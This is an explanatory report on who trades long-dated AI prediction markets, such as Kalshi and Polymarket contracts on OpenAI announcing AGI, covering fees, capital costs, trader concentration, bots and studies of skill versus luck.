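# Who trades long-dated AI prediction markets, and whether it biases their prices

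## What is a long-dated AI market, and why do professional traders mostly stay out?

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts on future events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so people often read a price of 44 cents as a 44% chance. Most of the money goes into contracts on sports, elections and cryptocurrency prices. A much smaller group of contracts concerns artificial intelligence (AI), and some of these settle years from now. The most prominent are on when a company will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person. A market is long-dated if its contracts settle more than about a year after the trade.

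Professional traders, meaning firms or people who trade for a living and weigh each trade against other uses of the same capital, appear to do little in long-dated AI markets. Prices there depend on the remaining traders, so anyone who quotes such a price as a forecast has reason to ask who those traders are and whether they push it in a predictable direction.

### How one AGI contract works

In January 2024 the US exchange Kalshi certified a contract titled "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), a register kept by the CFTC, the federal derivatives regulator, classes it as a binary option, a contract with only two possible payoffs. The crypto wallet Solflare also shows the question to its users. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the market resolves to Yes if OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announces by December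 31, 2029 that it has attained AGI. OpenAI is also the source that verifies the outcome. The page showed 44% for that deadline, 26% for an announcement before 2028 and 15% for one before 2027. These percentages are for an announcement, so the Yes side would lose if OpenAI built AGI without announcing it.

Every contract needs two traders. If one pays 45 cents for Yes, the other pays 55 cents for No, and the exchange holds the dollar until it can pay whoever was right. Kalshi takes neither side. Its *Who are you trading with?* explains that a "maker" posts an offer and a "taker" accepts it. The exchange charges a fee on the trade. Burch (2026), in *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?*, puts the maximum fee at about 1.75 cents a contract, for prices near 50 cents. Makers pay less, and settlement is free.

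Neither trader has to wait until 2029. The Information notes that holders of such contracts can keep them to the end or sell them earlier. Someone who bought No at 55 cents and finds a buyer at 65 next spring makes ten cents per contract before fees, whatever OpenAI later announces.

Early settlement is also possible, but it favors Yes holders. Kalshi's terms for a related AI contract bring the expiry date forward if the event occurs, as Rule 7.2 of its rulebook allows. On those terms, a Yes holder could collect on any day before the deadline, while a No holder would have to wait until it passed. A trader who thinks AGI is further off than the price implies would therefore have to tie up money for the full term or find someone to sell to.

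A market's volume is the total amount traded over a period, while its open interest is the number of unsettled contracts that traders currently hold. If Ann buys Yes while Ben takes No, volume and open interest are both one contract. If Ann then sells her Yes to Carla, volume rises to two, but open interest stays at one because Carla has replaced Ann in the contract with Ben. A busy market can therefore have little money at stake at any moment. The exchanges also count differently. Burch explains that Kalshi records each contract at its full $1 face value even if the buyer paid 40 cents, whereas Polymarket, its main rival, records the 40 cents.

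### Exchanges, play money and a forecasting site

Kalshi, founded in 2018, received its federal license in 2020 and takes deposits in dollars. Polymarket opened in 2020 and settles trades in USDC, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar. It reopened to American users only at the end of 2025. Manifold runs on play money, points with little or no cash value. Its users can write their own questions, which is one reason it has AI questions that the real-money exchanges do not. Late in 2025, The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI during 2026, while traders on Manifold thought AGI was about equally likely to arrive before or after 2036.

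Metaculus is often listed with these three, but it is a forecasting site. Its users submit probabilities, and the site combines them into a community forecast and scores each person's accuracy. Users don't trade with each other. Because they stake no money, they can't move the forecast further by betting more, and they forgo no interest on their money while waiting ten years for a question to resolve. The arguments below about capital and trading partners apply fully to Kalshi and Polymarket, less to Manifold, and hardly at all to Metaculus.

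### Savers, gamblers and sharps

Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish gave an influential explanation of why a legal exchange with an interesting question attracts so few serious traders. In *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024), they divide market participants into savers, gamblers and sharps, and argue that each group has better options elsewhere.

Stocks and bonds suit savers who want to build wealth because companies use the money to earn more and pay investors part of what they earn. In a prediction market, each winner's gain is another trader's loss, and after fees the traders as a group lose money. Paying interest on deposits helps, but Whitaker and Mazlish argue that it would still leave savers with nothing better than an ordinary savings product.

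Gamblers accept bets that lose money on average because they enjoy the thrill, and they want the result soon. The two writers found that in late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on the winner of that summer's Wimbledon, the biggest event in tennis, and £227,421 on a minor match then under way in Naples. Even for the 2020 US presidential election, 42% of the trading up to the vote took place in the final week.

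Those figures come from sports and politics, but the thinner evidence from AI markets fits the pattern. Bets on a single OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million when The Information wrote about them in late 2025. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) found dozens of AI markets, with $25 million in volume on which lab would have the top model on a given date. Kalshi runs a similar market on the best AI "this week".

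Sharps trade to profit from better analysis, so they need people who trade for other reasons. Whitaker and Mazlish compare a market without savers or gamblers to a poker table where every other player is a champion. Market size also matters, because a sharp's profit grows with it. A 1% edge on $1 billion is worth $10 million, twice as much as a 10% edge on $50 million.

The no-trade theorem of financial economics is a formal counterpart to the poker comparison. Suppose that all traders are rational and know this about one another, that they began with the same beliefs, and that none of them needs to trade for an outside reason such as insurance. One of them offers to sell Yes at 45 cents. The others decline, because a rational seller must have learned something that makes Yes worth less than that. The same reasoning applies at any other price, so no one trades, even though some traders hold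 valuable private information.

Whitaker and Mazlish treat this as a limit that markets approach as savers and gamblers leave. AGI contracts have not reached it, since people trade them. The most likely reason is that traders do not start with the same beliefs, which the argument assumes. People who follow AI disagree about AGI and know that they disagree, so they need not suspect that everyone offering a trade has private information. A professional still has reason to be suspicious, because the contract settles on a statement by OpenAI, and people inside OpenAI would know of that statement before anyone else.

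The newsletter writer wallstandmain reached a similar view of obscure, slow markets in *WTF Is Going On* in early 2026. Without a pool of losing bettors, informed traders can trade only with each other and often cannot agree on a price, so they have no reason to do the research.

### What the boom changed

Whitaker and Mazlish also predicted, wrongly, that prediction markets would stay small even if every legal obstacle disappeared. When they wrote, only ten contracts on Kalshi had more than $100,000 in volume. Combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to $24 billion in April 2026, by Burch's figures. It reached a record $44 billion in June, during the soccer World Cup, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

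The commentator Hanania says the 2024 essay changed his mind about prediction markets, and argues that it was wrong in a way that supports its larger points. The exchanges found a constant supply of questions that settle quickly, which attracted gamblers. Burch puts sports at around 85% of Kalshi's volume and 39% of Polymarket's, and sports, politics and crypto prices together at more than 90% on both.

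Little of the new money went to slower or more informative questions. Asterisk selected the two exchanges' markets from January 2024 to March 2026 whose prices might help someone make a decision. Monthly trading in that group peaked at $534 million around the 2024 election and had fallen to about $466 million by early 2026, while the platforms as a whole multiplied in size. The group covers wars, tariffs and interest rates as well as AI, so the decline shows a general neglect of such questions but is little evidence about AGI contracts in particular.

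### What a trader who is right would earn

Take a trader who has studied the question and puts the chance of an OpenAI announcement by the end of 2029 at 40%. No is then worth 60 cents, and the market sells it for 55. Seen from early December 2026, settlement is about 3.1 years away. The expected return is

(0.60 / 0.55)^(1/3.1) − 1 ≈ 2.8% a year

before fees and interest. A taker's fee of roughly 1.75 cents cuts that to about 1.8%.

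In December 2026, Kalshi was paying a variable 3.50% a year on both cash and open positions to customers with an average balance of at least $250. Interest brings the trader's expected return to a little over 6% a year before fees, but the trader would earn the same 3.50% by leaving the cash in the account. The 2.8% is the entire reward for making the bet, and the trader has a 40% chance of losing the whole stake even if the estimate is exactly right.

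A firm normally deals with such risk by making many small, unrelated bets, as it can over a season of basketball. This works poorly for AGI contracts, because those with different deadlines all depend on largely the same event. Long-dated contracts also tie up the firm's money for longer. On a match that ends tonight, the same expected gain of five cents on a 55-cent contract is a 9% return in a day, and the firm can use the money again tomorrow.

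The trader could do better by selling early. If the price of No rose to 60 cents within six months, the gain would be 9%. But the price will only rise if others buy No, and in a market without other skilled traders that may not happen before 2029.

Even a patient trader with cheap capital runs into the size of the market. Suppose traders hold 64,300 open contracts and the price is wrong by five cents. The whole error is worth

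64,300 × $0.05 = $3,215

and to collect it one trader would have to hold the correct side of every open contract, all bought at the uncorrected price. Buying moves the price, so the real profit would be smaller. Finance Magnates' *Wall Street Quants Move Into Prediction Markets to Hunt for Arbitrage* reports base salaries of up to $200,000 for traders on a new prediction-market desk at the trading firm DRW. At that rate $3,215 pays for about four working days, which is not long to spend on the future of AI.

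### Where the professional firms trade

Some large firms have entered prediction markets. Susquehanna, a Wall Street trading firm, joined Kalshi in 2024 as a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. In *A New Market for Risk*, published on its own site, Susquehanna calls itself the largest market maker in the field. Jump Trading followed in late 2025 and had about 20 people on its prediction-market team by July 2026, Advisor Perspectives reports. Jump also has deals to receive small stakes in Kalshi and Polymarket in return for its trading.

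Jump's sports trading is largely automated and profits in part from the habits of amateurs. During the World Cup, recreational bettors preferred backing a team to backing a draw, so the firm tended to do well when matches were drawn. Its head of prediction markets said that the tournament was harder to model than annual competitions because it happens only every four years. For AGI, there are no past examples to model. He also said that the firm wants to trade anything where it sees an opportunity, so it may later enter markets it doesn't trade now.

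*Quant Firms Boost Prediction Markets Trading Teams*, in Chief Investment Officer, describes a DRW job advertisement that lists market making, statistical models and arbitrage between platforms (buying on one exchange and selling the same thing for more on another). All of these earn money from repeated trades and temporary price gaps, and none requires a view on the distant future.

Many other firms have stayed away from prediction markets altogether. In April 2026, Citadel Securities, one of the world's largest market makers, was watching the industry but not trading event contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Looks at Prediction Markets as Trading Scales* (2026). *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reported in June that most market makers were holding off because of patchy liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) and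 legal doubts. By September, three financial firms, FalconX, Cantor and Phillip Capital, were opening more routes to Kalshi's contracts, according to *Institutional Access Increases in Prediction Markets* (Basar, 2026).

Kalshi's lists give the most direct evidence on which contracts market makers cover. In early 2024, Kalshi's *What is the market maker program?* named stock indexes, two currency pairs and Federal Reserve decisions. A later version, apparently from spring 2025, required market makers to quote prices for 98% of each hour, within set trading hours, in stock indexes, cryptocurrencies and a range of sports. By June 2026, Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program* was paying firms to quote prices on hourly New York weather, oil, 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts and which words Donald Trump would say in public. Whitaker and Mazlish had suggested that a subsidy could make up for the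 lack of savers and gamblers. Kalshi pays such a subsidy, but none of the three lists includes an AI contract.

The lists don't show whether the AGI contract has a market maker, because the 2024 page says market makers may also trade contracts it does not name. Someone may well be quoting both sides of the contract, though not necessarily a Wall Street firm. Kalshi describes its market makers as mostly individuals and small institutions, and most of its participants as retail traders.

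## How many people and how much money are in AGI contracts?

Retail traders in AGI contracts appear to be few. Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement is the only real-money one with a dated count of traders. By June 11, 2026, 504 people had traded about $78,000 in total on it. Kalshi's AGI contracts run for years longer, but the only dated figures for them are prices.

### The contracts and their prices

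Besides its OpenAI contract, Kalshi has one on whether any company will announce AGI. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the rule requires an explicit statement that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Claims of "near-AGI" or "AGI-like" systems do not count. Polymarket's contract pays Yes if OpenAI or an official representative announces by December 31, 2026 that OpenAI has created AGI. The trader count comes from Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades.

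On Manifold, a play-money platform, users of the *AGI When?* market bet on the year in which an AI will pass a demanding Turing test, where judges question a machine and a human by text and try to tell them apart. Manifold also has about two dozen yes-or-no markets with annual deadlines up to 2048, such as *Will we get AGI before 2028?*.

| Contract | Platform and source | Last deadline | Price of Yes | Volume | Traders | Date of figures |
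|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will OpenAI achieve AGI? | Kalshi, via Solflare | Dec 31, 2029 | 15% before 2027; 26% before 2028; 44% before 2030 | – | – | April 2026 |
| When will any company achieve AGI? | Kalshi, via Solflare | Dec 31, 2030 | 64% before 2029; 71% before 2030; 73% before 2031 | – | – | June 2026 |
| OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027? | Polymarket, via Struct | Dec 31, 2026 | 12–13% | $78,000 | 504 | June 11, 2026 |
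| AGI When? [High Quality Turing Test] | Manifold | 2049 or later | average year 2046 | Ṁ1.1 million | about 1,100 | May 2026 |
| Will we get AGI before 2028? | Manifold | Dec 31, 2027 | 15% | Ṁ150,000 | 305 | May 2026 |
| Will we get AGI before 2029? | Manifold | Dec 31, 2028 | 29% | Ṁ94,000 | 249 | April 2026 |
| Will we get AGI before 2030? | Manifold | Dec 31, 2029 | 61% | Ṁ79,000 | 224 | April 2025 |

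A dash means no dated figure is available, and Ṁ stands for Manifold's play money. None of these contracts has a dated open-interest figure. Only Polymarket's has a known spread (the difference between the best buying and selling prices). Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) put it at one cent on May 18. The prices are all at least five months old, and the last row is useful only as history.

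Kalshi's any-company price rises surprisingly little, by two cents, when the deadline moves from the end of 2029 to the end of 2030. In principle, a trader could have bought Yes on the later deadline for 73 cents and No on the earlier one for 29, or $1.02 for the pair. The pair would return $2 if the first announcement came during 2030 and $1 otherwise, so the trader would risk two cents to win 98. Perhaps few people compare the deadlines. The listed percentages may also not be prices at which anyone could have traded.

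Manifold's 2046 figure also needs careful interpretation. It is a probability-weighted average of the yearly outcomes, and an older comment on the same page mentions an average of 2031. Commenters there have argued that nobody is planning such a test and that no company will train an AI to lie well enough to pass it. The later year may therefore reflect doubts about the test more than about AI.

### Has any company announced AGI?

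No company appears to have made the explicit announcement that Kalshi and Polymarket require, and neither exchange appears to have settled these contracts. They could not have settled as No by early December 2026, because the earliest deadline is the end of that month.

OpenAI came close to claiming AGI in September, when it presented its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap". That would not be enough under Kalshi's any-company rule, since a company can speak of an AGI era without stating that it has achieved AGI.

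Polymarket's rule is more open to dispute. It makes OpenAI the primary source but also allows a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) gave the rule a C for clarity, because it allows several sources without specifying which prevails if they conflict. In an ambiguous case, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA decide the outcome.

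Kalshi's any-company rules also bar trading by anyone with material non-public information and anyone employed by the sources Kalshi uses to verify the outcome. Those sources include 19 news organizations and "company", which seems to cover the staff of whichever firm makes the announcement. If people obey these rules, some of the best-informed potential traders are missing from the market.

### What the averages can show

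Divided evenly, $78,000 comes to about $155 for each of 504 traders, or about $23 for each of the 3,371 transactions that Struct counted. Such small sums suggest that the traders are hobbyists who trade for interest, practice or reputation and accept returns that no professional would.

Trading volume and the number of accounts do not show how much money a typical person put in. If a single account had traded $40,000, the other 503 would have averaged about $76. Volume also counts a contract again each time someone resells it, and one person can run several accounts.

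Trading was also uneven. On May 18 Orrery recorded a lifetime volume of $68,800, with just $10 traded in the previous 24 hours. By June 3 the total had reached $78,330, according to ClearMarket, and eight days later it was still about $78,000. Roughly an eighth of the contract's trading took place in those 16 days, and then trading almost stopped. Either one determined buyer or a few dozen ordinary traders could have caused the burst.

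In June 2026 this contract had less than seven months left to run, so it was no longer a long-dated market. The Kalshi contracts that run to 2029 and 2030 would be a better guide to long-dated trading, but without their volumes and trader counts it is impossible to tell whether they are busier or quieter than this one.

### Six days of trades

Struct also lists the latest 25 entries in the contract's trading record, which cover about six days. They involve ten accounts and add up to $276. Half are for about $2 or less, and the largest, at $104, is more than a third of the total. One account bought 15.38 Yes contracts for $2.08 and sold the same number three days later for $1.77.

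The 25 entries record the two sides of 11 trades, and matching the numbers of contracts in them shows who traded with whom. In all 11 trades, one side was an account named either cheesymm or Drunken-Mentat. If Struct counted all 3,371 transactions in the same way, there had been only about 1,500 trades in the contract.

cheesymm sold Yes at 13 cents in five trades, and Drunken-Mentat sold No at 88 cents in the other six. Selling No at 88 cents has the same effect as buying Yes at 12, so the two accounts supplied both ends of the one-cent spread. Anyone who quoted this market as giving OpenAI a 12% or 13% chance that week was in practice quoting the offers of two accounts. A trader who is ready to buy or sell at the current price, and whose orders therefore set it, is called a marginal trader. Here there seem to have been two.

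Their reasons are unclear. Both accounts only sold during these six days, which is consistent with quoting prices for a small profit or with selling off an old position.

Traders closed 186 contracts over the six days and opened none. In five of the 11 trades, a Yes holder and a No holder both sold. A Yes and a No together are worth exactly $1, so Polymarket pays 12 cents to one seller and 88 cents to the other, less any fee, and cancels the contract. In the other six trades, one trader took over another's position. None of the trades had buyers on both sides, which would have created new contracts. Only 329 contracts changed hands in total, so this may have been a quiet week rather than a sign that traders are generally leaving the market.

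These trades show who was active but not who owns the contracts. Without a dated list of holders for any AGI contract, we cannot calculate the share that the largest few accounts hold.

### Is the problem AI, or the wait?

AI questions that settle soon attract far more money, so a lack of interest in AI cannot explain the small sums in the AGI contract. In the same June snapshot, Struct showed $1.82 million traded on whether Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, would have the best AI model at the end of the month, 23 times the total for the AGI contract. Traders had put another $634,000 into the equivalent contract on the Chinese company Alibaba and $225,000 into whether GPT-5.6 would come out by June 15. Traders also bet nearly $10 million on one OpenAI release in late 2025.

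The raw totals exaggerate the difference. The price of No in the Alibaba contract was close to 100%, so much of that money probably came from people paying 99 cents or more for an almost certain dollar a few weeks later. Polymarket measures volume by the price paid, so each of those shares adds nearly a dollar, while a Yes share in the AGI contract adds 13 cents. Some fast contracts are also smaller than the AGI contract. Two on which model would rank first on June 13 had drawn $59,300 and $51,500, although they had probably been open for a much shorter time.

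The fast contracts also differ from the AGI contract in what decides them. Anyone can check a model ranking each day and trade on the change, whereas the AGI contract depends on OpenAI's choice of words.

Manifold helps to separate the two explanations because traders there don't tie up real money while they wait for a market to resolve. Accrue's *Manifold Markets* ranks the platform's questions by play-money volume. Of 185,260 markets in June 2026, the sixth largest, with 4,463 traders, was on whether an AI could generate a full, high-quality movie from a prompt in early 2028. The fourteenth, with 1,105 traders, was on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. Ten of the 24 largest were on American politics.

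So people do trade distant AI questions in large numbers when waiting costs them little, though Manifold's users may also care more about AI than Polymarket's do. Manifold's markets with AGI deadlines are much smaller than the two above. The three in the table had between 224 and 305 traders each, fewer than Polymarket's contract. Interest is probably divided among the two dozen nearly identical markets.

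Traders will put money into a contract with a distant deadline if they expect an early answer. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* covers the company's value when it first sells shares to the public. It ends on December 31, 2027, yet it drew $319,365 in its first 11 weeks, up to November 4, 2026. Traders put only about a 2% chance on Anthropic failing to list by the deadline, and the page mentioned plans to start marketing the shares in mid-November. The AGI contract's Yes price of 13 cents, by contrast, implied that traders would most likely have to wait until the last day. The comparison is consistent with the expected wait deterring traders more than the deadline itself, although a company's share price is also a more familiar subject for a bet than AGI.

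### When two exchanges disagree

Dated prices give no clear evidence of a large gap between Kalshi and Polymarket on the same claim, as might be expected if few professionals watch AGI contracts. In late 2025 The Information reported a range of 11% to 15% across the two exchanges for an announcement during 2026. Kalshi's price was 15% in April 2026 and Polymarket's was 14% in mid-May, but these prices were taken weeks apart, so the comparison is rough.

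Even a wide gap could last, because so little money would be available for closing it. Suppose that on June 11 a Yes on Kalshi had cost 5 cents. A No on Polymarket cost about 88 cents at the time. A trader who bought both would seem certain to collect $1, whatever OpenAI did:

$1.00 − ($0.05 + $0.88) = $0.07

That is a 7.5% return in a little under seven months, or about 14% a year, before fees. But the visible buy and sell orders on Polymarket totaled only $9,139. Even if half of that had been offers to sell No at 88 cents, the trader could have bought only about 5,200 contracts and made roughly $360. An American might not have been able to make the trade, since Polymarket directs US users to a separate site, which may not list the same contracts.

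The profit would also depend on both exchanges settling the same way. Kalshi verifies its OpenAI contract from OpenAI alone, while Polymarket can also rely on news reports. After an ambiguous statement like OpenAI's remark about an "AGI era", Polymarket might pay Yes while Kalshi paid No, and the trader would lose all 93 cents. A 7% chance of that outcome would cancel the expected profit, ignoring the smaller chance that the exchanges split in the trader's favor.

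## Do a few accounts dominate trading on these platforms?

A few accounts dominate trading on Polymarket as a whole. About 1% of accounts do roughly four-fifths of the trading, and an even smaller group takes most of the profit. So it is not unusual that two accounts were on one side of every trade in the AGI contract during six days in June, though the reasons for the concentration there may differ. Nearly all the research covers Polymarket, because its trades are recorded on a public blockchain. Nobody appears to have published a measure of concentration for AI contracts alone.

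### Two measures, and the trouble with wallets

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of all trading that comes from the largest 1% of accounts. The Gini coefficient takes in the whole distribution. It is 0 when every account trades the same amount and approaches 1 when a single account does everything. With the amounts x₁ to x_N sorted from smallest to largest,

G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + N·x_N) / (N × total) − (N + 1)/N

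Take five accounts that have traded $1, $2, $3, $4 and $90. The largest has 90% of the total. The weighted sum is 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 450 = 480, so

G = (2 × 480) / (5 × 100) − 6/5 = 0.72

The highest possible value with five accounts is 0.80.

Researchers can see accounts, which Polymarket calls wallets, but not the people behind them. If the $90 trader had spread the same trades evenly over three wallets, the largest wallet's share would drop to 30% and the Gini coefficient to 0.49, although the same five people had traded the same amounts. Wallet data can also overstate concentration. Nechepurenko (2026) notes in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* that some people open accounts in bulk to collect promotional rewards. Each nearly idle wallet makes the busy ones look more dominant. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) point out in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction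 Markets* that several people may also share one wallet.

### How unequal the trading is

The broadest count is in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026), which covers 1.14 billion Polymarket trades, worth about $41 billion, from November 2022 to August 2026. The paper adds up what each of 3.1 million wallets traded. The top 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of the total, and the Gini coefficient was 0.962. That works out at about $2.1 million per wallet in the top 1% and $5,600 per wallet among the rest.

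These sums are much larger than the money people put at risk, because the study counts each trade for both parties and, like any measure of volume, counts a contract again each time it is resold.

Trading is also concentrated in a small share of "events", Polymarket's term for groups of related contracts, such as those on all the candidates in one election. The top 1% of events drew 64% of the volume. The platform-wide figures therefore mostly describe who trades in about 7,600 large events, and a contract with $78,000 of volume barely affects them.

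"The most active traders" can mean the wallets that traded the most money or those that traded in the most events. Only three wallets were in the top 100 on both measures.

*Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) separates makers, who post offers, from takers, who accept them. The top 1% of makers accounted for 84.1% of maker volume, while the top 1% of takers accounted for 69.7% of taker volume. The gap matters because makers choose the prices at which others can trade. The paper also shows that raw trade records can overstate volume. Two addresses that belong to the platform's own routing system appear as the taker in about half of the recorded trades, and removing those records reduces total volume from $60.9 billion to $28.6 billion.

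Kalshi does not release trading histories by account, so outsiders cannot repeat these counts there. But Crane (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, analyzed anonymized records of Kalshi's 2024 election markets and found that traders with more than 100 trades accounted for most of the volume. That suggests a similar pattern on Kalshi, at least for an election.

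### Who takes the profits

Profits are at least as concentrated as trading. In April 2026, press reports such as *Study: You Are Almost Certainly Not Making Money At Polymarket* (Edelstein, 2026) said that the top 1% of Polymarket traders had taken 84% of all gains and that 70.8% of users had lost money. The paper behind those reports, *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026), has since been revised. Its June version puts the share of gains at 76.5%, for the top 1% of users *who made a profit*.

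The top 1% of winning traders is a much smaller group than the top 1% of all traders. Co-author Charles Martineau puts the share of losing traders at around 69%, according to The Edge Singapore. If the other 31% of the roughly 2.5 million wallets in the data made money, the top 1% of winners would be about 7,700 wallets, or 0.3% of all wallets. The April and June percentages may therefore describe groups of different sizes.

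Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tend to be makers, who post limit orders, while unsuccessful ones tend to be takers, who use market orders. Traders who did well in one month were somewhat likely to do well in the next, but they caution that this may reflect which traders are in the sample rather than skill.

In another 2026 working paper, Roberto Gomez-Cram and three co-authors tried to separate skill from luck among 1.72 million Polymarket accounts that traded between 2023 and 2025. As Nechepurenko describes the test, a computer keeps the events, contracts, amounts, prices and times of an account's bets, but decides at random for each event whether the account bought or sold, then calculates the profit. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the account counts as skilled if fewer than 5% of the random histories did as well as the real one.

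Suppose an account has traded in five events, winning $20, $10, $5 and $3 and losing $8, for a profit of $30. Reversing a bet turns a gain into an equal loss, or a loss into an equal gain, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible histories. Five of them bring $30 or more: the real one, the one with no losses, and those where the account loses only the $5 bet, only the $3 bet, or only those two. Random outcomes would therefore produce at least this profit 5/32, or 16%, of the time, so the account counts as a lucky winner. If it had won all five bets, the figure would be 1/32, about 3%, and it would pass. With only four events, even an account that won every bet would fail, because the figure would be 1/16.

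The test classified 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners. This figure alone is weak evidence of skill, because about one in twenty unskilled accounts that have traded in enough events would pass a 5% threshold by luck. The researchers found better evidence when they classified accounts on some of the events and tested them on others. Of the skilled accounts, 44% passed again, compared with the roughly 5% expected from luck alone. The second set of events was chosen at random, not from a later period, so the result shows that the skill extends across events but not how long it lasts.

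Skilled winners and market makers together took a little over 30% of the gains. The rest went to lucky winners, who made up 29% of all accounts. crypto.news reports that only 12% of the top earners were in the skilled group, and that about 60% of lucky winners lost money on a different sample of events. A ranking of Polymarket's biggest winners is therefore a poor guide to which traders are skilled.

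The skilled accounts also do not do most of the trading. *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram's summary of his own work, attributes most of the movement of prices toward the right answer to about 3% of accounts, while the majority of accounts generate most of the volume. If 1% of wallets do 79% of the trading, many of the largest wallets must belong to people or programs that did not pass the skill test. Large accounts and skilled accounts are clearly not the same group, though how much they overlap is uncertain because the two studies cover different periods.

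### Ordinary users and automated accounts

The typical user trades in small amounts. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks from May 7. The median account made 46 trades on 10 days, with an average trade of $6.50, and lost less than $2 overall. About a quarter made fewer than 10 trades.

Even this probably overstates how active most people are. Pew found its accounts by taking the 4,000 most recent trades in each of ten busy events, a method more likely to pick up frequent traders than occasional ones. The Edge Singapore reports that almost half of the two million wallets active since early 2025 had made or lost less than $10.

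At the other extreme, 11% of the accounts Pew studied made at least 1,000 trades in the six weeks. Their average trade was about $6, nearly the same as the typical user's, but they traded far more often. The typical account in this group lost around $140, and more accounts lost over $1,000 (33%) than made that much (27%).

Many of the busiest accounts are computer programs. *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, examined 1.65 billion trades from September 2025 to August 2026. It counted a wallet as automated if, in some month, the wallet placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. These 12,685 wallets were 0.5% of the total but made 63% of all trades and 28% of the trading by value. By August 2026, an automated account was on at least one side of almost half the money traded.

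These programs do not reliably make money either. In markets that both opened and settled between August 11 and 19, 34.4% of the automated wallets made a profit after fees, compared with 37.8% of the others.

Bitquery also sorted the money by how long each market still had to run at the time of the trade.

| Time left before settlement | Amount traded | Automated accounts' share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | $5.1 billion | 55.3% |
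| 15 minutes to an hour | $1.4 billion | 31.1% |
| An hour to a day | $16.2 billion | 26.1% |
| A day to a week | $3.5 billion | 19.3% |
| More than a week | $3.9 billion | 16.2% |
| Market still open in August 2026 | $4.0 billion | 21.6% |

Two-thirds of the money changed hands within a day of settlement. The automated share of trading falls steadily as the time to settlement grows, which fits the idea that programs profit from speed. The share is higher again in the last row, where the AGI contracts belong. That row mixes markets that were about to settle with others that had years to go, so we can't tell from it which of them the programs preferred, or whether multi-year contracts have little automated trading.

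### What carries over to multi-year AI contracts

AI contracts are too small a part of Polymarket for us to learn much about them from platform-wide averages. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, which run to March 2026, buyers spent $260 million on contracts labeled "Tech", or 1.1% of all their spending. Of that, 90.5% went to contracts that had already settled. At most about $25 million, or 0.1% of all spending, went to technology contracts that were still open, and many of those would have settled within weeks. Some AI contracts may carry another label, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

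The test for skill requires results from many events, so it cannot assess people who specialize in AGI. Gomez-Cram and his co-authors ran their main analysis on accounts that had traded in at least ten events. Someone who has bought only AGI contracts may have traded in one or two, neither of which has resolved. Nechepurenko also objects that the working paper does not break down its skilled accounts by category. Sports, politics and crypto made up about 90% of the volume in the study. Skill in those categories might mean hearing of a basketball injury before others do or reading cryptocurrency flows well, and neither helps much in predicting when OpenAI will announce AGI.

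Other filters also exclude or misclassify such people. To remove fake trades that only create an appearance of activity, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe drop buyers who deal mostly with a few partners. They add up the squares of each partner's share in a wallet's trading and exclude wallets that score 0.5 or more. A wallet with only two partners always scores at least 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The study would therefore exclude an honest hobbyist who traded only the AGI contract, and only with cheesymm and Drunken-Mentat. Conversely, a program that traded only a contract with 11 trades in six days would pass for a person in Bitquery's test, because no account could trade every minute in that contract.

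Slow contracts seem to offer large accounts little profit, given how those accounts make money. Posting limit orders is profitable when many people accept them. In the six days of trades in June, 329 AGI contracts changed hands with a one-cent spread, so even a trader who earned the whole spread on every contract would have made only $3.29. Large accounts also profit by reacting quickly to news, but a contract on an announcement years away may go months without any news that matters.

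Gomez-Cram, however, says that the skilled accounts make prices more accurate throughout a market's life, not just at the end. Qin and Yang found smaller forecasting errors in markets with wide spreads, and think this is because niche subjects attract informed specialists. An AGI contract might attract them too, although the one on Polymarket had a narrow spread. Both findings come from settled markets, few of which concern AI.

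Trading in a long-dated contract could still be highly concentrated because few people trade it. Polymarket's AGI contract has 504 accounts, so the top 1% is five accounts. If trading in the contract were as unequal as on the whole platform, those five would have done about $62,000 of its $78,000 in trading, or roughly $12,400 each, and the other 499 would have averaged $33.

This is an illustration, because trading can be much more or less concentrated in one contract than across the platform, where a program's trades in thousands of markets all add to its total. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) reports that in one large contract, on whether US forces would enter Iran by the end of April, a single wallet accounted for 16% of the $9.78 million traded over four days near settlement. In the AGI contract, one person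 with a few hundred dollars could have dominated trading during the six days in June.

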